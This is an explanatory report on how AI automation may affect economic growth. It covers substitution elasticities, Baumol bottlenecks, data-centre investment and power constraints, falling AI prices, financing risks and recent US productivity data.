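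Better design can replace some building work. With unlimited design time, a construction company could plan walls that arrive ready-made from a factory and, before pouring any concrete, find every place where a pipe would hit a beam. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, when design becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to building, people use about 0.5 percent more of it relative to building. At zero, they use the two in the same proportions whatever the prices.

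With an elasticity of 0.5, free design would let the five builders finish 20 houses a year. If the designers joined them, the company would finish 40, four times as many as at the start.

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy that produces with labour alone. If a share s of its tasks becomes free and everyone who did them moves to the remaining tasks, then:

**new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (1 − elasticity))**

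This follows from a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones that many later papers build on. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
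| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |

Automating the last few tasks raises output the most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating the first 10 percent of tasks raises output by about a fifth, while going from 90 to 95 percent quadruples it. But output stays finite as long as the elasticity is below one and people still have to do some of the tasks.

### Why the four-factor formula fails for large changes

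The four-factor formula is exact only if each task's share of spending stays constant, which requires an elasticity of one. If the elasticity is below one, a task's share shrinks as the task gets cheaper, so the formula overstates the gain from large savings.

The next table again shows how many times larger output becomes, assuming that labour does all the work and AI lowers the cost of half of it.

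| Fall in cost on half of all tasks | Four-factor formula | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Free | Infinite | 4 | 2 |

The formula is nearly correct for a saving of 36 percent, about what firms might get from the latest agents. It gives three times the right answer for a saving of 99 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. By then the cheaper half of the work takes only 9 percent of spending, so little is left to save. Forecasters can therefore use the formula for the next few years, but not for an economy in which AI does half the work at almost no cost.

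### Baumol's effect

The economist William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive, their products became cheaper, and people spent more of their income on services that had hardly improved. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

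Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on childcare. Productivity grows by 5 percent a year in software and not at all in childcare, so overall it grows by 2.5 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, software's share of spending falls to 38 percent after 20 years and 27 percent after 40. Overall growth slows to 1.9 percent and then 1.3 percent, even though productivity in software still grows by 5 percent a year.

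Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose only to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computer prices fell faster than computer use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one. The data come from a 2024 release, so they miss much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

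Baumol's effect need not be large over a decade. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that the drag on American industries is small if customers will buy more from the industries whose prices AI lowers, or if workers and capital can move freely into the industries AI helps less. In the house example, this means the drag is small if design can replace building work, or if designers can become builders.

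Workers do not move freely between fields at present. Korinek and colleagues calculate from American survey data that when unemployed people from office, professional, sales and management jobs find work, only 19 percent take a job outside those fields. For managers and professionals, the figure is 10 percent. The finding by Filippucci and colleagues also applies only to gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year. It is good evidence that Baumol's effect would not invalidate a forecast like Goldman Sachs's, but we can infer little from it about an economy in which AI does most of the work.

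### What economists know about the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from research on how easily firms replace workers with machines in general. A review of many such studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating new tasks, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are. They therefore use 0.3.

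Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one.

The estimates probably differ so much because they compare different kinds of work. An architect and a draughtsman can do much of each other's job, so a study of narrow occupations could find an elasticity above one. Broad groups of occupations should give a lower figure, because workers in different groups, such as architects and bricklayers, can't do each other's jobs. Substitution is also easier over longer periods. A builder can't change much about a house that is half finished, but over 20 years the industry could move most of its work into factories.

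An elasticity of substitution above one for some pairs of jobs does not mean the whole economy works that way. If it did, making even one task free would make output infinite, which is a good reason to assume a figure below one for essential tasks. But all the estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, so we can't infer from them how people would rearrange production if half of today's work cost almost nothing.

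### How the hardest tasks restrain growth

Aghion and colleagues show that automation can continue indefinitely without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output grows by about 2 percent a year. In one of their examples, the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because the tasks they do are scarce and everything else depends on them.

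Jones and Tonetti argue that this is roughly what has happened since 1950. A firm usually automates a task when a machine becomes slightly cheaper than a person, so it gains little at first and more later, as the machine keeps improving and the person mostly doesn't. They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, US TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower, even if the machines doing already automated tasks had improved as much as they did.

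These figures depend on how many tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti estimated this by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken them over. The answers imply that the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks automated each year. If the true rate were half that, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical argument is therefore plausible but relies on a weak measurement.

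Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation speed up research as well as production. In one scenario AI continues past trends, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, and growth exceeds 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Output then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task, but if people always have to do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

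The numbers come from a draft dated 29 March 2026, which states that they may change. They have since changed, and Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives the fast scenario's growth in 2040 as 13 percent. That scenario also begins with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are better read as an illustration than a forecast.

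Whether growth keeps accelerating in the model depends on how strongly each round of automation helps to bring about the next. When machines approach but never quite reach full automation, Jones and Tonetti measure this with:

**feedback ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ growth in output**

Growth explodes if this value is above one. It is almost exactly one when people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, the elasticity is 0.3 and output grows by 3 percent. Using the computer industry's automation rate of about 4 percent instead gives two. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 in the first calculation gives 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even without faster automation. The slow scenario therefore rules out explosive growth less firmly than its 2.5 percent figure suggests, although the explosion could still be many decades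 away.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of a single burst of automation. If AI did all the work of the software industry for free, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. If it did all computer-based work, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. In calculating these surprisingly small gains, they assume that everyone whose work AI takes over produces nothing afterwards. The next table keeps the elasticity at 0.3 and relaxes that assumption.

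| What happens after AI does a third of GDP for free | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|
| Displaced workers produce nothing else | Just under 20% |
| Displaced workers move to the remaining jobs | 48% |
| They move, and investors add capital until its return is back to normal | 170% |

The bottleneck is equally tight in all three rows, but the number of people and machines working on it differs. The smallest figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the first months after such a change but a poor guide to the following decades.

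### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Any fixed set of remaining tasks limits output, but the limit rises as the set shrinks. At an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30 percent a year would require AI to take over about 17 percent of the remaining work every year, ten times the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past. After 15 years, people would be doing about 6 percent of the work they do now. Other improvements in technology, which this calculation ignores, would make 30 percent growth easier to reach.

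The singularity that Davidson and colleagues simulate also depends on automation advancing fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks. Growth speeds up in their model partly because better technology in one field of research helps the others. The fast scenario in Jones and Tonetti's model also ends in an explosion. The main difference is timing, since Davidson and colleagues' model reaches a singularity within six years and Jones and Tonetti's takes more than 30.

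Potlogea and Ho go further and call Baumol effects overrated. Their model uses an elasticity of about 0.6, twice the figure used by Jones and Tonetti, and they report that growth usually still accelerates greatly even when bottlenecks are much tighter. The labour-only formula helps to explain why: at 0.6, making 30 percent of tasks free would multiply output by about 2.5. If this took five years, growth would average 20 percent a year, similar to the rate in their simulations. But growth would stay that fast only while AI kept taking over new work at almost no cost.

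*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about an earlier draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, lists features that their model leaves out. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding them back. If electricians became scarce and expensive, for example, more engineers would try to design wiring that anyone could install. The model also assumes that a machine either does a task or has no effect on it, but AI can help people with the tasks they still do.

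Both criticisms are fair, but high wages have always given inventors a reason to automate scarce work, so past rates of automation already include some of this effect. The remaining tasks may also be unusually hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find difficult, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room.

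Research also has bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a computer can invert a matrix instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that progress could be held back even if research were fully automated. Doubling the number of research teams may not double discoveries the way doubling the number of factories doubles car production, because identical teams may make the same discovery. And if some experiments have to wait for the results of others, even a million AI researchers could spend much of their time waiting. This is a serious objection to a singularity within six years, but a weaker objection to growth that speeds up over several decades.

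### Which jobs would be the bottlenecks

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI will not directly affect construction, repair, factory work, transport, farming, cleaning, food preparation, personal care, health care support or protective services by 2030. Robots can already do much of the work in driving and warehouses, so the list is only a rough guide for 2030 and a poorer one for later decades.

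Some jobs outside the list could remain bottlenecks for longer. Jones and Tonetti expect people to spend at least several more decades calming patients with dementia at night, running kindergarten classes, rewiring renovated buildings and negotiating delicate business deals. Korinek and colleagues count teachers, nurses and managers among the workers AI can affect. AI probably can write their lesson plans, patient notes and reports, but a kindergarten still needs an adult in the room even if AI does all the paperwork.

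Wages should show where the bottlenecks are. In the extreme scenario for 2030, pay in the occupations that AI does not affect is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, while pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower. In the substantial scenario, pay is 5.9 percent higher in the unaffected occupations and 0.3 percent lower in office and professional jobs. If electricians and care workers start to get much larger raises than programmers and accountants, that would suggest AI is making office work plentiful faster than workers can move to the jobs it can't do.

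## The capital, chips and electricity the gains require

AI can take over work only if companies have enough chips to run it, data centres to house the chips and electricity to power them. American companies now spend about as much on these, relative to GDP, as earlier companies spent on railways, and they still can't get all the chips and power they want. But the cost of getting a given result from AI is falling very fast, so each chip can do more.

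### Spending on data centres in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns many warehouses (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*).

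Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that the United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. Companies would have bought some of that equipment without AI, so he also compares the spending with its 2015–2022 trend and finds that it is higher by 1.3 percent of GDP.

The table compares the boom with earlier ones, using historical figures from Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). In March he projected that data centres would take 2.8 percent of GDP a year. The September version of the paper, from Brookings (2026), raises this to as much as 3.6 percent.

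| Investment boom | Share of US GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre-optic cable, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| Data centres and their equipment, 2026 | about 2.5% |
| Data centres, projected to 2032 | up to 3.6% |

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so these figures don't show that AI accounts for most of the growth. Suppose computers make up 1 percent of GDP. If American factories made them all, growth of 37.4 percent would add about 0.37 percentage points to GDP growth. If 90 percent come from abroad, as Furman assumes, the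 contribution is only about 0.04 points.

Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that the data centre boom had raised the level of GDP by only 0.3 percent by the third quarter. Adding the consumer spending encouraged by the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6 percent. He assumes that three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. Carollo and colleagues put the share at about half, which would leave more for American producers. The difference matters for GDP this year but hardly at all for later productivity, because a chip made in Taiwan is as useful in an American data centre as one made in Arizona.

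Data centres also compete with other projects for builders, equipment and loans. Private investment in everything except data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and factory construction fell by 22 percent over the past year. Home building also shrank in the third quarter. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) explains that data centre investment pushes interest rates up, though weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. AI is unlikely to be the only cause of these declines, but to the extent that it contributes, the loss of factories and homes offsets part of the economy's gain in computing power.

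### How much capital the forecasts need

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 imply very different amounts of investment. In the substantial scenario, the economy has 13.8 percent more capital at the start of 2030 than it would without AI. Capital is worth 3.5 times annual GDP in their model, so the extra amounts to about 48 percent of a year's GDP. Companies would have to add nearly all of it in the three and a half years from mid-2026.

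| Scenario for 2030 | Extra capital | Relative to a year's GDP | Extra investment needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.3% | 8% | 2.3% of GDP |
| Substantial | 13.8% | 48% | 14% of GDP |
| Extreme | 56.3% | 197% | 56% of GDP |

These figures exclude the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. The current excess of 1.3 percent of GDP is a little over half of what the modest scenario requires and about a tenth of what the substantial one does. If spending on data centres rises as Van Nieuwerburgh projects, the modest scenario is achievable. The extreme scenario would take more than half of GDP, which is unrealistic.

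Cheaper equipment would narrow the gap, because when a chip does twice as much for the same price, statisticians count it as more capital. Korinek and colleagues also found that scarcer capital would shrink the gains but not eliminate them. Still, the comparison is a good reason to treat their larger GDP figures as what AI could support eventually, rather than by 2030.

### Chips and electricity

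A campus for training AI may need about 200 megawatts of electricity, the amount that 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that such a campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for substations and grid connections.

At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the campus would use about $140 million of electricity a year. That is small compared with the $5.6 billion of equipment, which may last only five years, so the campus's owner could afford to pay two or three times as much for power. Getting the power soon is much harder than paying for it. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that grid capacity, transmission lines and permits can take several years to obtain, and he regards electricity as the main constraint on large training sites.

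The Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects US electricity use to grow by 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). Commercial use, which includes data centres, should grow by 3.7 percent in 2026. That would bring it to 1,557 billion kilowatt-hours, slightly above household use of 1,546 billion, according to 吳's *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高* (2026).

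Developers plan far more data centres than this growth could power. They could add as much as 200 gigawatts between 2026 and 2032, four times the roughly 50 gigawatts that already exist. Running around the clock, the new sites would use about 1,750 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 40 percent of the 4,390 billion that the EIA expects American power companies to generate in 2026, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Growth of 2.2 percent a year adds nearly 100 billion kilowatt-hours each year, enough for about 11 gigawatts of data centres if all other use stayed flat. At that pace, powering the planned sites would take about 18 years rather than the seven in developers' plans.

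Utilities could speed up, and some data centres could generate their own electricity. But natural gas supplies 40 percent of American electricity, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), and gas turbines are scarce. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 about Carollo and colleagues' paper, reports that the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five. It also reports that some local governments have restricted data centres because of the electricity and water they use.

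The grid operator PJM, which serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, is already short of generating capacity for 2028/29. It holds auctions in which power companies promise to have generators available in a future year. The promises for 2028/29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM considers necessary for a reliable supply, or about 34 campuses' worth. The shortfall does not make blackouts certain, but it leaves PJM less room to connect large new customers.

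Chips are scarce too, especially the fast memory that AI processors need. Soto and colleagues note that two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's main type of computer memory. Carollo and colleagues find that prices of memory and other data centre inputs have climbed, and that higher prices for such goods and for software have raised overall inflation. In the year to March 2026, American consumer prices for video, audio, photographic and computer equipment rose by nearly 8 percent, after falling by about 3 percent a year for three years.

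A shortage of equipment, rather than money, has limited Microsoft's spending. In October, the company cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data centre capacity, though its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

*The Epoch Brief* reports an estimate by Jason Li of Epoch AI that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has roughly 160 million workers. But an agent's hour is worth much less than a person's if someone has to redo the result, so for now AI's reliability limits its output at least as much as the number of chips does.

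### The falling price of AI

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) finds a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year.

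Prices fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given level of performance, perhaps because its developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Two years later, the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year. The table applies both rates to a task that uses $10 of computing today.

| Rate of fall | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | $10 | 77 cents | 6 cents | half a cent |
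| 4.7-fold a year | $10 | $2.13 | 45 cents | 10 cents |

Even at the slower rate, computing soon costs almost nothing compared with the person who checks the result. If the clerk at the trench firm spends $10 worth of time checking a quote that took $10 of computing, the total cost falls from $20 to $10.77 after a year at the faster rate, and stays just above $10 however cheap computing becomes. Test scores also capture little about retries and failed attempts, so the cost of finished work probably falls more slowly. AI companies that are losing money may also be charging less than their services cost.

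Total spending can still rise while the price falls. It changes by:

**change in the number of tasks × change in the AI work per task × change in price**

If people give AI three times as many tasks, and each takes five times as much AI work, spending rises by 15 percent even if the price of that work falls 13-fold (3 × 5 ÷ 13 = 1.15).

Both increases are plausible. Few firms, if any, would pay $10 to have AI check a routine email for errors, but many would pay 6 cents. As AI improves, people give it harder tasks that only the newest models can do. Thompson finds that much of the recent progress on tests required more expensive models. Agents also run longer and check their own work.

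If the use of AI grows more slowly than its price falls, as happened with computers after the dot-com boom, total spending on it will fall, and users will gain more than the companies that built the data centres.

### Who gains while chips are scarce

Suppose AI can do a job for much less than a person costs, but there are only enough chips for a few firms to use it. Firms bid against each other for the chips, so the chip owners can charge nearly as much as an employee's pay. The work gets done with fewer people, but most of the saving goes to the chip owners. Workers in the same job have to compete with AI, which holds down their wages.

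As companies build more chips, their price falls and the gains spread to customers. Workers whose jobs AI can't do also gain, because each has more equipment and cheap AI output to work with. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of sudden automation, wages also start to recover once investment catches up. How soon these gains arrive therefore depends partly on how fast companies can build data centres and power stations.

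Investors appear to expect large profits for the owners. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American listed companies since the launch of ChatGPT. Share prices reflect profits investors hope for, so the rise does not show that workers have already lost income.

### Whether the spending can pay for itself

The owner of an AI campus has to replace equipment as it wears out, pay for electricity and give investors a return. Suppose the computing equipment lasts five years and the buildings and grid connections 20, and investors want 10 percent a year. In billions of dollars, the campus must then earn:

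**5.6 ÷ 5 + 2.6 ÷ 20 + 0.10 × 8.2 + 0.14 ≈ 2.2 a year**

If the equipment became obsolete in three years instead of five, the figure would rise to about $3 billion. The assumed 10 percent is not high, because investors who lent money for Hyperion, a $30 billion data centre that Meta will use in Louisiana, earn 6.58 percent, and shareholders take more risk than lenders.

The four largest companies plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026. At the same ratio, that investment would have to earn nearly $200 billion a year. The true figure is lower, because some of the money will go to warehouses and other ordinary assets. But the companies plan to invest again in 2027, and they would have to earn an additional return on that investment.

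AI companies are growing fast enough to make this conceivable. In October, Epoch AI put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Cloud businesses, which rent out computing power, are growing quickly too. Google's more than doubled its revenue in a year, and Microsoft's grew by 48 percent. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Some of what AI companies pay for computing comes from their investors rather than their customers, so growth in cloud revenue does not fully prove that users value AI enough to pay for the data centres.

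Technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits. In late 2025 their capital spending began to exceed the cash from their operations, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

Much of the borrowing does not appear in the companies' accounts. Meta sold 80 percent of Hyperion to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. Meta rents the site under four-year leases and can leave when one ends, but it has promised to pay the difference if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum. According to the credit rating agency Moody's, the largest cloud companies have $970 billion of lease commitments, including $660 billion that is not on their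 balance sheets. If demand for AI fell, lenders, pension funds and other investors would therefore lose money along with technology companies' shareholders.

### If investment collapses

Furman estimates that if the data centre boom ended and the gains in AI share prices disappeared, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be a noticeable slowdown but nothing like a recession. Imports again keep the effect small, because much of the lost business would be in Taiwan and Korea.

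The estimate comes from a single model in which a bust is roughly a boom in reverse. Debt can make a bust worse, because borrowers who can't repay cause losses for lenders, who then lend less to everyone else. Liaquat Ahamed, who wrote a history of the American railway boom of the 1870s, says in Fortune (2026) that he is "genuinely frightened" by the comparison. Van Nieuwerburgh, however, thinks it would be premature to say that AI threatens the whole financial system.

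Investors can lose a lot of money on something that remains useful. Many American railway companies went bankrupt after the crash of 1873, but trains kept running on their tracks. Telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed at the time, and after many of them failed, the cable carried cheap internet traffic for decades.

The same could happen to an AI campus. If its owner fails and someone buys the nearly new campus for $3 billion, the original investors lose $5.2 billion. The campus can still do as much computing as before, but the buyer needs to earn only about $0.9 billion a year from it instead of $2.2 billion. Firms that use AI could then pay less than half as much for it, so a crash might speed up adoption for a time.

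The benefit would not last as long as it did with railways or cable, because about two-thirds of the money spent on an AI campus goes on equipment that may be obsolete within five years. If a crash came in 2027, most of today's chips would be worn out or outdated by the early 2030s, leaving mainly the buildings and grid connections. Trained AI models would also survive, along with what firms had learned about using them.

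A collapse would therefore do more damage to future gains than to existing ones. Firms could keep using current AI to draft documents and write code, which is most of what the smaller forecasts require. But companies would train fewer new models and build fewer chips, so it would take longer to develop AI that can do the work it can't yet do. This would undermine the forecasts of explosive growth most, because they depend on people reinvesting a large part of the extra output.

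*Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026) estimates the effect of a milder disappointment, in which firms adopt AI more slowly, gain less from it and cut back their investment. In that case, world GDP grows by about 2.2 percent a year in the 2030s rather than 2.4 percent, which would leave the world economy about 2 percent smaller after ten years. Most of that loss could occur even without a crash, because AI that saves firms less than they hoped also adds less to output.

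## What productivity statistics show so far

American output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s. AI probably explains only a small part of the change, because growth picked up before many firms were using generative AI. Most of the faster growth since 2023 came from extra equipment and from firms working their staff and machines harder. Evidence from the past year is more favourable to AI, but it comes mainly from a few industries.

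### Output per hour since 2019

Output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December. It has grown by an average of 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 percent average of the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

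Output per hour has risen by about 17 percent since late 2019. If it had kept growing by 1.5 percent a year, it would have risen by about 11 percent, so it is now roughly 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. That 5 percent includes any effect of AI along with all other causes.

Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, then raised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. The revision looks large because an annual rate shows what would happen if the quarter's growth continued for a year, which roughly quadruples any correction. The estimated rise in output per hour over the three months went from 0.9 percent to 1.2 percent. Growth over the whole year also changed much less, from the 2.1 percent in the bureau's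 *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

Measured productivity growth also depends on which businesses are counted. Over the same year, output per hour rose by 5.0 percent at corporations outside finance and fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since late 2019.

### Investment, effort and technology

Output per hour can rise for reasons that have little to do with new technology. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, divides recent growth into its sources, shown in the table in percentage points a year. The row for skills and experience is what remains after subtracting the other sources, and the first figure for capital is approximate.

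| Source of growth in output per hour | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour, and harder use of workers and machines | about 0.7 | 1.3 | +0.6 |
| TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Skills and experience of the workforce | about 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 |

TFP therefore accounts for about a fifth of the acceleration. In the computer boom from 1996 to 2004, output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year and TFP by 2 percent, nearly three times its current rate.

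These TFP figures exclude changes in utilisation, which is how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Economists remove these changes because they can raise output per paid hour without anyone learning anything new. When orders are scarce, for example, the trench-digging firm's two workers are paid for eight hours a day but dig for only six. When orders pick up, they dig for all eight, and output per paid hour rises by a third, a gain the firm cannot repeat the next year.

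Economists cannot directly observe how intensively workers and machines are used, so they estimate it, and adjusting for it can turn a measured rise in total factor productivity (TFP) into a fall. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly TFP data, business output per hour grew by about 2.0 percent over the year to mid-2026. More intensive use of workers and machines contributed 1.5 points, and extra capital and skills about 0.9 points. TFP rose by 1.1 percent before the adjustment and fell by 0.4 percent after it.

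A fall in TFP may come from measurement errors or from the unrecorded investment behind the productivity J-curve, so it does not necessarily mean that firms have lost know-how. But anyone who believes that AI has already made the whole economy much more efficient has to explain why TFP has not risen.

Some of the extra capital is chips and data centres for AI. Building them can raise output per hour even if AI has not yet made anyone outside the technology industry better at their job.

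### When growth picked up

The timing is the best evidence that something other than AI started the acceleration. Chad Syverson, one of the economists behind the J-curve theory, dates the start of the faster growth to mid-2022 in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Americans were also changing jobs and founding businesses more often as the pandemic eased, which may have moved people into more productive work. Syverson thinks AI could be contributing by now, and that this becomes more plausible the longer growth stays high.

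Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve similarly find, in a November 2026 paper, that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually. They did most of their analysis in June, so the paper largely misses the second half of 2026, when growth was stronger and firms had access to more capable models. Later in November, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson also said he expected AI to raise demand and prices now and to help productivity only later (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

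One alternative explanation is that firms kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later let staffing shrink. If a firm has ten employees but work for only nine, output per hour rises by 11 percent when one leaves and nobody replaces them. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by Philip Luck at the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that this explanation fits the industry data. Growth in hours slowed most from 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021.

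Luck also compares the present with the internet boom. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, up from its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose too. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace, while growth in hours has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. That resembles the recovery after the 2008 financial crisis, when productivity rose because employers cut hours faster than output fell.

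The comparison with the 1990s is less convincing than the industry evidence. Li notes that growth in the supply of workers has slowed along with employers' demand for them, so output could hardly have accelerated as it did then. Without some gain in productivity, slower growth in hours would have slowed output growth. Output also commonly grows faster than employment. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, it has done so by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950.

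Public finances depend heavily on whether the gain lasts. CSIS cites a Congressional Budget Office calculation that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year reduces federal borrowing by about $300 billion over a decade. Luck estimates that the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more than it expects if the whole gain from slower growth in hours later reversed.

### Industries that use AI most

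If AI is raising productivity, productivity should have grown most in the industries that use AI most. Economists have tested this in several ways and got different answers.

| Analysis | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Up to 2024 | No link between an industry's exposure to AI and faster productivity growth |
| Li | 2024–25 against 2006–19 | Of the four sectors that use AI most, only professional services contributed more than before |
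| Economic Innovation Group | 2019–25 against 2007–19 | A positive link, but weak enough to be chance |
| St. Louis Fed | Year to mid-2026 | Unusually fast growth in the information sector |
| Morgan Stanley | Note of November 2026 | More than 80 percent of the improvement in industries highly exposed to AI |

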